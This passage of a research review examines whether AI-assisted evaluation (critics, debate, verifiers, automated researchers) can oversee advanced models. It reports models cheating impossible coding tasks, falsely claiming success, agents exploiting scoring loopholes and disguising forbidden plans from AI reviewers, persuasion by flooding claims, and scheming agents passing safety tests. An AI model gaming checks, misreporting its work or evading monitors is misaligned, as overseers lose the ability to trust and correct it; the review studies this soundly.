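A skeptic can point out that the verifier improved while the human evaluators fell behind. A proponent can reply that this is why people need verifiers. The experiment doesn't test that reply, because the verifier produces a score, not a criticism that a person could confirm. An evaluator who relied on the score would be trusting the verifier, and the only reason to trust it here is that the researchers trained it on known answers.

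The experiment also suggests that developers can't easily avoid the problem by rewarding outcomes alone. When the researchers trained the prover only to get the right answer, it became the most accurate solver, but people found its solutions harder to check. Training for clarity as well restored much of the lost legibility but somewhat reduced accuracy, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Developers who reward only results may therefore make human evaluation needlessly difficult, with or without assistance.

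### Who checks the checker?

A program can check the answer to a grade-school math problem, but the quality of a proof depends on every step. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a model that writes proofs and a verifier that looks for flaws in them. The developers alternated between improving the verifier and using it to improve the proof writer. The writer also earned reward for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them.

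The verifier tended to report flaws that didn't exist, as CriticGPT did with code. The developers added meta-verification, a further check that assesses the verifier's criticisms, and report that it removed most of the invented flaws. As proofs got harder, they spent more computing power on verification and used the results as new training labels, without human annotation.

This is close to recursive reward modeling without a human at the upper levels. DeepSeek reports strong results on competition mathematics, so the verifier was evidently good enough for the generator to keep improving on such problems. That supports the prediction that critics can keep pace with generators, but only in mathematics, where Wentworth already expects evaluation to go well. If the verifier and the meta-verification missed the same kind of error, the automatic labels would train the next verifier to miss it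 too, and the developers would find the problem only by checking proofs some other way.

### Cheating and false claims of success

Current models sometimes try to get credit for work they haven't done. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, cites figures from the developers' own reports on two models from 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures measure different behavior, so they don't show which model is more honest.

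These rates also don't apply to everyday work. Cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task, although a model can always report that it failed. The researchers think these behaviors get worse as tasks get harder, with impossible tasks as the limiting case. They add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

The figures fit the skeptics' prediction that models will learn to look successful, but they don't establish that training on human approval caused the behavior. A model could learn to cheat from automated tests, without any human judge. The figures also don't measure how often models would fool a reviewer who has a critic. Impossible tasks would be a good way to measure this, because every claim of success on one is false and no expert is needed to supply the answer. Researchers could mix impossible tasks with possible ones and count how many false claims reviewers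 accept with and without a critic.

### How persuasive are models already?

Training matters less if models can already persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people compete to change strangers' minds in 18,978 online conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance, and they could win up to £1,000.

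The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. But the effects on opinion faded. In conversations the researchers followed up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

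The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

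Listeners were very poor at noticing false claims. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how much the listener thought the persuader had made things up was only 0.05. If raters judged a model's work the same way, a reward model trained on their judgments would learn to give higher scores to work with more claims and would hardly penalize false ones.

That is an inference, because the listeners weren't doing an evaluator's job. They were giving opinions on policies, which have no answer key, and nobody had asked them to find errors. They also had no critic and heard only one side, as in a consultancy. The researchers had prompted the models to persuade instead of training them to, so further training might widen the gap.

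The study also suggests two ways to help an evaluator. One is to limit how much a model can write, as several debate experiments already do. These limits may partly explain why persuasive debaters did so little harm in those experiments, but they would be too tight for a model submitting a large program or a long research report. The other is to check claims automatically. At one minute per claim, a listener would need 37 minutes to check what the AI said in a 14-minute conversation. The study used a system that extracted each claim and searched the web to check it, but only for its own analysis. Showing listeners the results during the conversation would test whether a critic can undo the advantage a model gains by making many claims.

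### Training against people who have critics

None of these experiments trains a model against human judges assisted by AI critics, which is the case the two sides disagree about. Wen and colleagues trained against stand-ins for unaided people, while Kirchner and colleagues and DeepSeek trained against machine checkers. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on AI assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, with the 2022 critiques of summaries as an exception.

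The missing experiment could reuse much of Wen and colleagues' design. Researchers would collect judgments from people working with a critic, train a reward model on those judgments, and train the generator against it. They would then have people with critics judge answers the generator gave before and after training, on tasks with known answers. The generator and the critic would both need to see the full problem, to avoid the flaw that Chandna and colleagues found. The critic should also keep learning, because a fixed evaluator is easier to exploit.

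If people assisted by critics accepted no more wrong answers after the model was trained to win their approval than before, proponents would have the evidence they most need, at least for that kind of task. If they accepted many more, adding a critic would only have changed which mistakes get through. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues had most of what this experiment needs but skipped the training step because of the cost.

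## Does assisted evaluation work on research, where no answer key exists?

Researchers could use programs or reading questions to train a model against people assisted by critics, because they can look up the right answers afterward. Nobody can look up whether a new piece of alignment research is right. Leike most wants to hand this work over to AI, and Wentworth and Dai most expect reviewers to go wrong on it, so both sides agree that this is the case that matters. Most of the new evidence comes from AI agents that have begun doing research. They have done well on problems with a numerical score, but badly in a careful test on work that could not be scored that way.

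### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In 2024, Leike placed research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, so competent experts may disagree.

One research project usually contains both crisp and fuzzy tasks. Suppose a team is testing whether a new training method makes a model more honest. Writing the training code is crisp, since the code either does what the team specified or doesn't. Choosing which situations to test is fuzzier. Judging whether good test results mean the model will be honest after release is very fuzzy, because the team has to decide before it can see how the released model behaves.

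People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. They recognize buses in photographs, for example, though hardly anyone can write down a rule for doing so. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute worry about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their example in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is the aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves, without good evidence. An AI critic trained on the physics of 1880 would probably have made the same mistake.

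Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it, and his three categories help explain why alignment research is such a mixed case.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment | Carlsmith's view of the human track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a score improved | Lowering the rate at which a model cheats on tests | Easiest to judge |
| Normal science | They compare claims with experiments, or check the mathematics | Finding that a model trained on insecure code misbehaves in other ways | Fairly strong |
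| Conceptual research | They think and argue | Deciding which threats a safety plan must cover | Weak, with lasting disagreement |

Carlsmith's categories depend on how people can check the work, not on how much insight it requires. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. He thinks much of alignment research is normal science, with the advantage that experiments on AI models run at computer speed. He proposes automating that part and using the extra labor to improve the oversight methods that conceptual research will need.

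An agent looking for misbehavior in a model has to decide which behavior to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. A commenter on Leike's 2026 essay argued that the whole research process requires such judgments, so developers can't separate out the fuzzy parts and check only those.

### Leike's disappointing year with fuzzy tasks

Leike wrote in January 2026 that his team had focused its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. He said the team didn't really know why, but guessed that the tasks it had labels for don't benefit from reasoning.

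If that guess is right, the problem lies in the test tasks rather than in assisted evaluation. The guess is plausible because researchers can only get trustworthy labels where experts agree, and experts may agree most on things they can judge almost immediately. But Wentworth's view also predicts this result, and the guess explains a failure after the fact. To test the guess, the team would need fuzzy tasks that have reliable labels and that people judge better the longer they think.

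Leike's optimism in *Alignment is not solved* comes partly from research that people can score. Where no score exists, he suggested writing a rubric, training a model against it and rewriting it each time the model finds a loophole, until the rubric is hard to cheat. He also noted that Claude had been passing his team's interview on research brainstorming since early 2025, and that in an informal poll, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Both facts are evidence that the models are capable, but not that anyone can tell their good research from their bad.

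His other main reason was that researchers will be able to read the work of an automated researcher that is at their own level. Carlsmith agrees that judging human-level research is much easier than judging superhuman research, but he points out that people rarely judge a colleague's work from the text alone. They also know something about how the colleague produced it. He calls this process-focused evaluation, while output-focused evaluation looks only at the result.

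His example is a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because few suspects could invent one so consistent. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would prove very little. Similarly, a manager's code review may catch an employee's innocent mistakes but miss a bug he hid on purpose. The review is good enough as long as she has reason to think he isn't hiding anything. Researchers usually have such reasons to trust one another but fewer to trust an AI system, so being able to read its work may not be enough.

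### How honest research could mislead everyone

The Institute's researchers, who include Irving, make an argument that is stronger because it doesn't involve deception. They ask what could go wrong even if AI systems don't sabotage the research, leaving aside cases where the research fails and everybody knows it.

They imagine a developer building a series of agents. Agent $N$ and a group of human researchers study how to align Agent $N+1$, then combine everything they learn into an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that Agent $N+1$ is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys Agent $N+1$, which then helps to assess Agent $N+2$. The argument that this could go badly wrong has several steps:

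1. Developers can't measure alignment directly, because that would mean putting a powerful system where it could do serious harm and waiting to see what it does.
2. Researchers therefore measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests, or experiments on small models that they have deliberately made misaligned.
3. Someone has to judge how much the stand-ins reveal about the real system. This is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.
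4. If developers train agents on people's flawed judgments, the agents will make errors that fit those flaws, and reviewers with the same flaws will miss them.
5. In most fields, later work exposes such errors. Here, the event that exposes the error might be the release of a misaligned system.

Most of these steps also apply to research by people, but the Institute's researchers think AI would make the errors harder to spot. They cite the pressure to please reviewers, shared blind spots, and mistakes that people wouldn't make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. A human reviewer might not think to check for that, but an AI critic might, since it reads file names much as the tested model does.

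The volume of work is another problem, because reviewers in a hurry check less. Agents may also start to invent the measurements they optimize, and a flaw in one would then affect every later study that relied on it. Finally, the solution for a superintelligent system might depend on arguments that no person can follow.

The argument rests mostly on a chain of plausible claims rather than on measurements. Its weakest step is probably the inference that because reviewers have systematic flaws, the errors they miss will be serious. Reviewers could be consistently wrong about small matters and right about large ones. But the argument doesn't require a treacherous AI, so evidence that current models behave well does little to answer it.

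### Ten papers and one wrong assumption

Even if every paper is sound on its own terms, the assessment that combines them can be wrong. The Institute's researchers give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. They don't give numbers, but some made-up ones show how large the effect can be.

Suppose the developers initially think there is a 50% chance that the new agent is scheming. Each of ten papers reports a test that the agent passed. An honest agent always passes, and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a probability of $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, of passing all of them. After ten passes, the developers should put the chance of scheming at about 0.1% as well.

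Now suppose that all ten tests assume that a scheming agent would show certain signs, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming agent passes every test. The probability that a scheming agent passes all ten is then

$$0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.101,$$

and the chance that the agent is scheming, given ten passes, is $0.101/(1+0.101)$, or about 9.2%. That is more than 90 times the developers' estimate, although nobody has made a mistake in any of the ten papers.

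Extra papers of the same kind barely help. With 100 of them, the chance of scheming would still be 9.1%. But if one good study of the assumption cut the chance that it was wrong from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1.1%. A critic that checks the papers one at a time for errors would probably not suggest that study, but a critic that asked what all the papers take for granted might.

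Real cases would be harder, because nobody would know which assumptions the papers share. The researchers add that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them seem related. Asking an agent to pick the few papers that matter most would make combining them easier, but the developers would have to trust the agent's choice.

### When splitting up the judgment helps

Recursive reward modeling or debate might break a safety assessment into questions such as how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new agent. That question is also fuzzy, and experts may disagree about it. The Institute's researchers think splitting up the assessment is still useful if people can judge each part more accurately than the whole, but they say nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

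For splitting an assessment into parts to help, the parts may need to be much easier to judge than the whole. Suppose a reviewer judges a whole assessment correctly 70% of the time, and a critic helps her split it into five questions, all of which she must get right. If her errors are independent, she needs to be right about 93% of the time on each question to match her old accuracy. At 90% per question, she gets all five right only 59% of the time, which is worse than before. At 95%, she gets all five right 77% of the time, a modest gain. She can be less accurate on each question if the conclusion can still be right when one part is wrong, as with the majority vote in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' drug example.

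The answers must also be combined into one assessment. In an ordinary debate, the conclusion is true if every part of the argument is true, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another in unknown ways. Someone who judged each of the ten papers perfectly but treated them as independent would still arrive at 0.1% instead of 9.2%. Prover-estimator debate works with probabilities, but people still have to judge whether the evidence is independent.

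### Agents on a problem with a score

Leike's strategy of focusing on measurable research has had striking results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues gave Claude agents an open problem in oversight, weak-to-strong supervision. In this setup, a weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a strong model has to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for an AI that surpasses them.

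The researchers scored each method by its performance gap recovered (PGR). If $a$ is the strong model's accuracy after training with the method, $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, and $a_{\text{true}}$ is the accuracy that the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{true}} - a_{\text{weak}}}.$$

For example, if the weak model gets 60% of answers right, the strong model trained on correct labels gets 80%, and the new method gets 75%, the PGR is 0.75. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

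The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. One of the four was a form of critique-based oversight, in which the strong model learned to write critiques that helped the weak one judge, so critiques closed less than a quarter of the gap in this small setting. The weak model had only half a billion parameters, so it may have been unable to use the critiques, like the weakest judges in the debate experiments.

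Nine Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000. The researchers could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have. This is an example of evaluation being easier than generation in alignment research, though the researchers expect harder-to-verify ideas to appear eventually if developers reward only outcomes.

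The gains were less impressive outside the original setting. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the result improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that they had set up the method badly.

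The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. An agent could learn a hidden label by submitting its predictions twice, with only one answer changed, and comparing the scores. On mathematics problems, agents noticed that the most common answer was often the right one. When the researchers blocked some of these tricks, the agents found others. Some of the shortcuts passed a test on harder problems meant to catch methods that don't generalize. The researchers concluded that people should test the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, which requires an answer key for those datasets.

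### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a broader test, in which Claude agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety training. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the score and tried again.

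The score combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved every one. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one more benchmark secret. On all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The gains also carried over to larger models and to conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the misbehavior. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

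Experienced researchers also submitted ideas for seven of the problems, after up to eight hours of work each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't see their results and revise, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem.

The researchers chose these problems because a benchmark, not a fallible person, determines whether a fix works, so the study shows little about assisted human judgment. It does show how a score can miss damage to a model. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check was too coarse to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered the models' instruction-following scores on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The researchers reported these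 drops, but an automated process based only on whether the check passed would have recorded ten successes.

The study used AI reviewers. One read each method's code before training and blocked anything that broke the rules, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. A third looked for cheating after each run and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, which another AI review confirmed. In eight of these, the agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewers, but none of the eight produced a leading result. That is mildly encouraging for the use of AI critics, though the count includes only cheating that an AI monitor could recognize, and the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

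Another experiment resembles Leike's plan to have each generation of models help align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on an automated audit, while the released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. This suggests that a weaker model can do much of the measurable work of aligning a stronger one, although the audit is one of the stand-ins the Institute's researchers worry about.

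### Agents on problems without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, judged research without a benchmark. They gave a Claude Opus 4.8 agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers and asked each paper's authors to grade the result. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model that works with tables is given unfamiliar data. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus money for computing.

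The authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed that the agents had reviewed the literature and run hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. But the agents gave up on their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and then presented weak negative results as findings. One author called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal could work. A second run on one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

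The AI reviewers are the part most relevant to critique-based oversight. The agents could request reviews from outside AI tools and from a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds of revision, the separate copy never recommended accepting either paper, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. On the personas paper, both the AI reviewer and the human expert complained that the traits under study looked hand-picked. On the other paper, both objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't show that none would work, and this was the expert's main complaint.

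The critics found the flaws, but their reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. As a result, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. In critique-based oversight, a person would decide which objections matter, so a proponent can fairly see this as a case where a critic would have helped a human judge.

But Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how accurate the AI reviews were, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts just as often. To measure accuracy, the researchers would need to include some good papers. One outside tool also recommended accepting early drafts, so different critics gave the agents conflicting advice.

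The experiment also doesn't test the Institute's main prediction, which is about work that looks right but is wrong. These papers looked wrong to the experts, and the team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their data. The agents may not have been capable enough to produce convincing errors, and nobody had trained them to win these reviewers' approval. The experiment covered only two questions, which the reviewers had already answered in their own way, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers.

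Judging the work also took a lot of time. Team members spent over a hundred hours analyzing the agents' logs, according to their account on AI as Normal Technology. Few projects could spend that long on every result, or find a reviewer who had already spent months on the same question.

### Do the people in charge still understand the work?

Leike's argument that people can read the research works only if they actually read it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They also cite a randomized study by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers who learned a new tool with AI help understood it less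 well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

Their proposal, published in October 2026, is to test the people instead of the research. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as a change to a training method, and ask those responsible to explain it in a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, with AI allowed for finding and displaying material but not for answering questions. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem. A group that failed repeatedly would lose permission to release anything.

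Auditors could check only a sample. If a fraction $f$ of the work would fail, $n$ random audits find at least one failure with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. With $f=25\%$, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one, but $f=5\%$ requires 90. Random audits would therefore detect a general collapse in understanding quickly but could easily miss a rare failure in one important project.

The audits would not show that the research is correct. A team could understand all ten papers in the earlier example perfectly and still share their wrong assumption. Bodkin and colleagues ask for deep understanding of how a system's design and code work, but only for "familiarity" with the findings and the analysis of results, where the Institute's researchers expect the most dangerous errors. Still, a critic can't help a reviewer who isn't reading, and Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "leads" requires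 a person to supervise and approve the output but not to understand it.

Bodkin and colleagues also say there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. There may be undocumented cases, since companies don't publish everything about how they train their models. The claim also depends on what counts as a protocol, because companies do use AI reviewers to check code. But if the claim is right, these companies have come to rely on AI for much of their research without publicly showing that assisted evaluation works outside experiments.

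Researchers disagree about how worrying that is. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, said that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, though people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. He also expected a lot to break down once models far exceed human ability.

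## Why do the present results fail to decide between the two sides?

Greenblatt's two opinions are compatible, because good results with current models are only weak evidence about models that far exceed human ability. Most of the experiments have this weakness or a similar one. A result is evidence for one view over another only if it was more likely under that view, and most of these results were about equally likely under both.

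### How far a result should move opinion

Suppose a reader starts out thinking that the proponents and the skeptics are equally likely to be right. An experiment then produces a result that had probability $p$ on the proponents' view and probability $s$ on the skeptics' view. By Bayes' rule, the reader should now believe the proponents' view with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+s}.$$

Neither side has published the probabilities it assigns to possible results, so the numbers in these two examples are invented. In the first, researchers plant bugs in short programs, and reviewers catch more of them with a critic's help. Proponents might give this result a probability of 0.9 and skeptics 0.8, because skeptics also think reviewers can confirm a bug once somebody points it out. In the second, developers train a model for a long time to write research proposals that reviewers with critics will approve,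 in a field without settled standards. Specialists then find that most of the approved proposals are sound. Proponents might give this result 0.7 and skeptics only 0.15.

| Experiment | Proponents' probability of success | Skeptics' probability of success | Belief in proponents' view after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Research proposals | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

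About 13 independent successes with planted bugs would shift the reader's view as much as one success with research proposals. Real results are not independent. For example, at least three of the debate experiments used questions from QuALITY, a collection of questions about stories.

When both sides expect a test to succeed, a failure is more informative than a success. A failure in a test with planted bugs would change the reader's beliefs more than five times as much as a success would.

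### The main findings against the predictions

Few people on either side forecast a particular experiment, so most of the expectations below are inferences from their general arguments.

| Finding | What proponents expected | What skeptics expected | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics help people find planted flaws | The same | The same, where people can check the critique | Hardly |
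| Larger critics gain on larger summary writers | Critics keep pace | No trouble until models pass a threshold | A little, for proponents |
| The DC gap did not shrink with scale | A small gap that stays small | A lasting gap, because models can't explain everything they know | A little, for skeptics |
| People adopt the AI's mistakes | Help does more good than harm | Critics sway people in both directions | Somewhat, for skeptics |
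| Debate beats consultancy when the judge can't see the text | The same | The same, with short arguments and verified quotes | Hardly |
| Debate helps less when the judge sees everything | Debate still helps | Little help when the judge lacks ability | Somewhat, for skeptics |
| Training on approval misleads unaided raters | The same, which is why they want critics | The same | No |
| Proof writers and verifiers improve together | Critics keep pace | Success, because mathematics has precise concepts | Hardly |
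| Little progress on hard fuzzy tasks | At least some progress | Little progress | Somewhat, for skeptics |
| Agents beat researchers on scored problems | Success | Possible success, since a benchmark does the judging | No |

The three findings that best separate the two sides all favor the skeptics, but that doesn't mean the evidence as a whole does. Proponents have had many successes, though mostly on tests that skeptics also expected them to pass, so the failures stand out.

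Each of the three failures also has another possible explanation, which makes it weaker evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a year of little progress on fuzzy tasks had a probability of 0.3 if the proponents were right and 0.8 if the skeptics were. Such a year would lower belief in the proponents' view from 0.5 to 0.27. But Leike guesses that his team's test tasks were unsuitable. If there is an even chance that he is right, and any method would have failed on unsuitable tasks, the probabilities become 0.65 and 0.9, and belief falls only to 0.42.

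### Why so many results suit both sides

In many of the experiments, people could have judged the work themselves with enough time, so skeptics had little reason to predict failure. Weak comparison conditions also made failure unlikely. According to a talk by one of the debate researchers, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in an earlier experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Adding almost any opponent would have improved on that, whether or not debate favors the truth.

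Artificial gaps between judge and model weaken the evidence in both directions. When critiques help a judge who couldn't see the text, a skeptic can say that the judge lacked only facts. A proponent can explain a failure with a very small model as judge by saying that people are better judges. Researchers can't easily avoid this problem because, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out, they can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than people. Misbehavior in such models is often easy to catch, since they tend to write out their intentions as they reason.

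Planted flaws hide the effect the two sides disagree about most. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 errors, 90 of them familiar and 10 in the critic's blind spot. The critic catches 90% of the familiar errors and 20% of the others, and each round of training removes the errors the critic caught.

| Stage | Familiar errors | Blind-spot errors | Share of errors the critic catches |
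|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 83% |
| After one round | 9 | 8 | 57% |
| After two rounds | 0.9 | 6.4 | 29% |

People who plant flaws tend to plant familiar ones, so a planted-flaw test would give the critic a score of about 90% at every stage. Proponents could correctly point out that training has removed more than nine-tenths of the errors, and skeptics that the critic now misses most of those that remain. They would still disagree about whether training adds new errors in the critic's blind spot, as Wentworth expects. Settling that requires an experiment that trains the model against the assisted judge and then counts the model's natural errors.

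If critique-based oversight fails only once models pass some threshold of capability, successes before then are weak evidence that it will keep working. A skeptic might be sure that the method will break down within the next ten generations of models and think each generation equally likely to be the one where it does. She would then give it a 0.9 probability of success with the next generation. Even if proponents were certain of success, someone undecided between the two views would raise their belief in the proponents' view from 0.5 to only 0.53 after one success, 0.67 after five in a row and 0.83 after eight. By the eighth generation, models might be capable enough that developers could not recover from a failure.

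Proponents such as Leike and Christiano expect the method to break down eventually, so a breakdown at a very large capability gap would not surprise them. They need to know whether the breakdown comes before or after AI systems can do most alignment research, and none of these experiments measures how close a test is to that point.

### Can either side be proved wrong?

Leike's plan requires assisted evaluation to work far enough, but he has not said how far that is. When his team made little progress on fuzzy tasks, he relied more on research that can be scored, so the lack of progress did not reduce his optimism. He could make the claim testable by naming the hardest kind of work on which assisted evaluators must succeed, and how often they could approve bad work before he would give up the plan.

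Proponents of debate have discounted one kind of bad result, false claims by the critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton discuss a Google DeepMind experiment that trained a model against a critic and an AI judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model replaces the human judges used in RLHF. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that the critic may lie, and that this would still be "the correct operation of the debate protocol", because developers use the critic only in training and keep only the generator's first answer. By this standard, a transcript full of false criticism is not evidence against debate.

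We can still test clearly whether the generator's answers are right, but only on problems with known answers. A lying critic would also matter more if the judges were human, since people tend to adopt an AI's mistakes.

Skeptics take a similar risk when they predict a threshold without saying where it is, or a failure that nobody will notice, because any success is then compatible with their view. An untestable claim can still be true, and many skeptics fear a failure that nobody can see. But they can't cite a disappointing experiment as support for such a claim if they would also have held it after a success.

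The skeptics could spread their expectations over future generations of models, as the imaginary skeptic above does. They could also name an early warning sign. Barnes and Christiano have come closest to naming one, since anyone can build long arguments now and check whether judges can tell the honest ones from the obfuscated ones.

People also disagree about which experiments test debate. One commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky and colleagues about their experiments, said that the setup sounded like "a scaffolded grader" instead of adversarial debate. The critic could agree with the proposed solution, and the researchers replied that they had meant to test a more collaborative form. This is a fair disagreement, but if people settle it only after seeing the results, either side can dismiss results it dislikes by saying that the experiment did not test debate.

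### Tasks that only experts can judge

The UK AI Security Institute's researchers suggest testing oversight on tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard. This is sandwiching applied to fuzzy tasks. For example, researchers could give people without legal training arguments about a contract dispute. Half would be sound, and half would be appealing but rejected by experienced lawyers. Some readers would have a critic, and others would work alone.

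If readers with a critic rejected nearly as many unsound arguments as the lawyers did, while still accepting the sound ones, that would favor proponents. If the critic made readers more confident but no better at rejecting unsound arguments, that would favor skeptics, especially Dai. The unsound arguments need to be appealing, because both sides expect people to reject clumsy ones.

The 2026 debates about unfamiliar science come close to deciding between the two sides, but Carro and colleagues asked about claims with settled answers, so the tasks were fairly crisp. They also had judges read a debate about one claim and then answer a question about a related claim. A judge who had learned something about the subject should do better on the related question, while one who had only been persuaded by a good argument might not. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers count this as a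 benefit that carried over, but their significance test gave $p=1.0$, so the rise is no evidence that it did.

When panels of similar judges deliberated, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed when the judges were more diverse.

Expert knowledge limits this design, because a question may be too broad for any single expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, by Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), offers a partial way around this. They use specialists who can only rule answers out, as when a cardiologist says that a patient's problem is not heart disease. Researchers pick one of the $K$ possible answers at random and ask the specialist in that area whether it is right. Among the questions where the specialist says no, let $q$ be the share on which the model avoided the answer that the specialist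 ruled out. The estimate of the model's accuracy is then

$$(K-1)q-(K-2).$$

With four options and $q=0.9$, the estimated accuracy is 70%. Nobody has to know the full answer, but at 70% accuracy the method needs almost four times as many labels as ordinary grading to be equally precise. It also works only for multiple-choice questions on which the specialists' rejections are reliable, so it could extend the test to broader questions but not to less clear-cut ones.

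### Research that is already finished

The Institute's researchers also suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, so that the researchers know the answer but the model can't have read it. One version would give an agent the notes, code and meeting records of a finished project and measure how well it continues the work. Another would have non-experts work with AI help on problems that have already been solved, while researchers vary how the team reviews its work.

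Researchers could test critique-based oversight on finished research projects. They would cut off each project's record halfway and have a model propose several next steps or draw conclusions from the results so far. Reviewers with and without a critic would then decide which to accept. The results would favor proponents if reviewers with a critic mostly approved conclusions that later work confirmed. They would favor skeptics if those reviewers were no better than reviewers working alone, or more confident about conclusions that later failed. Dai's view is slow to test on new research because researchers must wait to see which arguments survive scrutiny, but other people have already scrutinized finished research.

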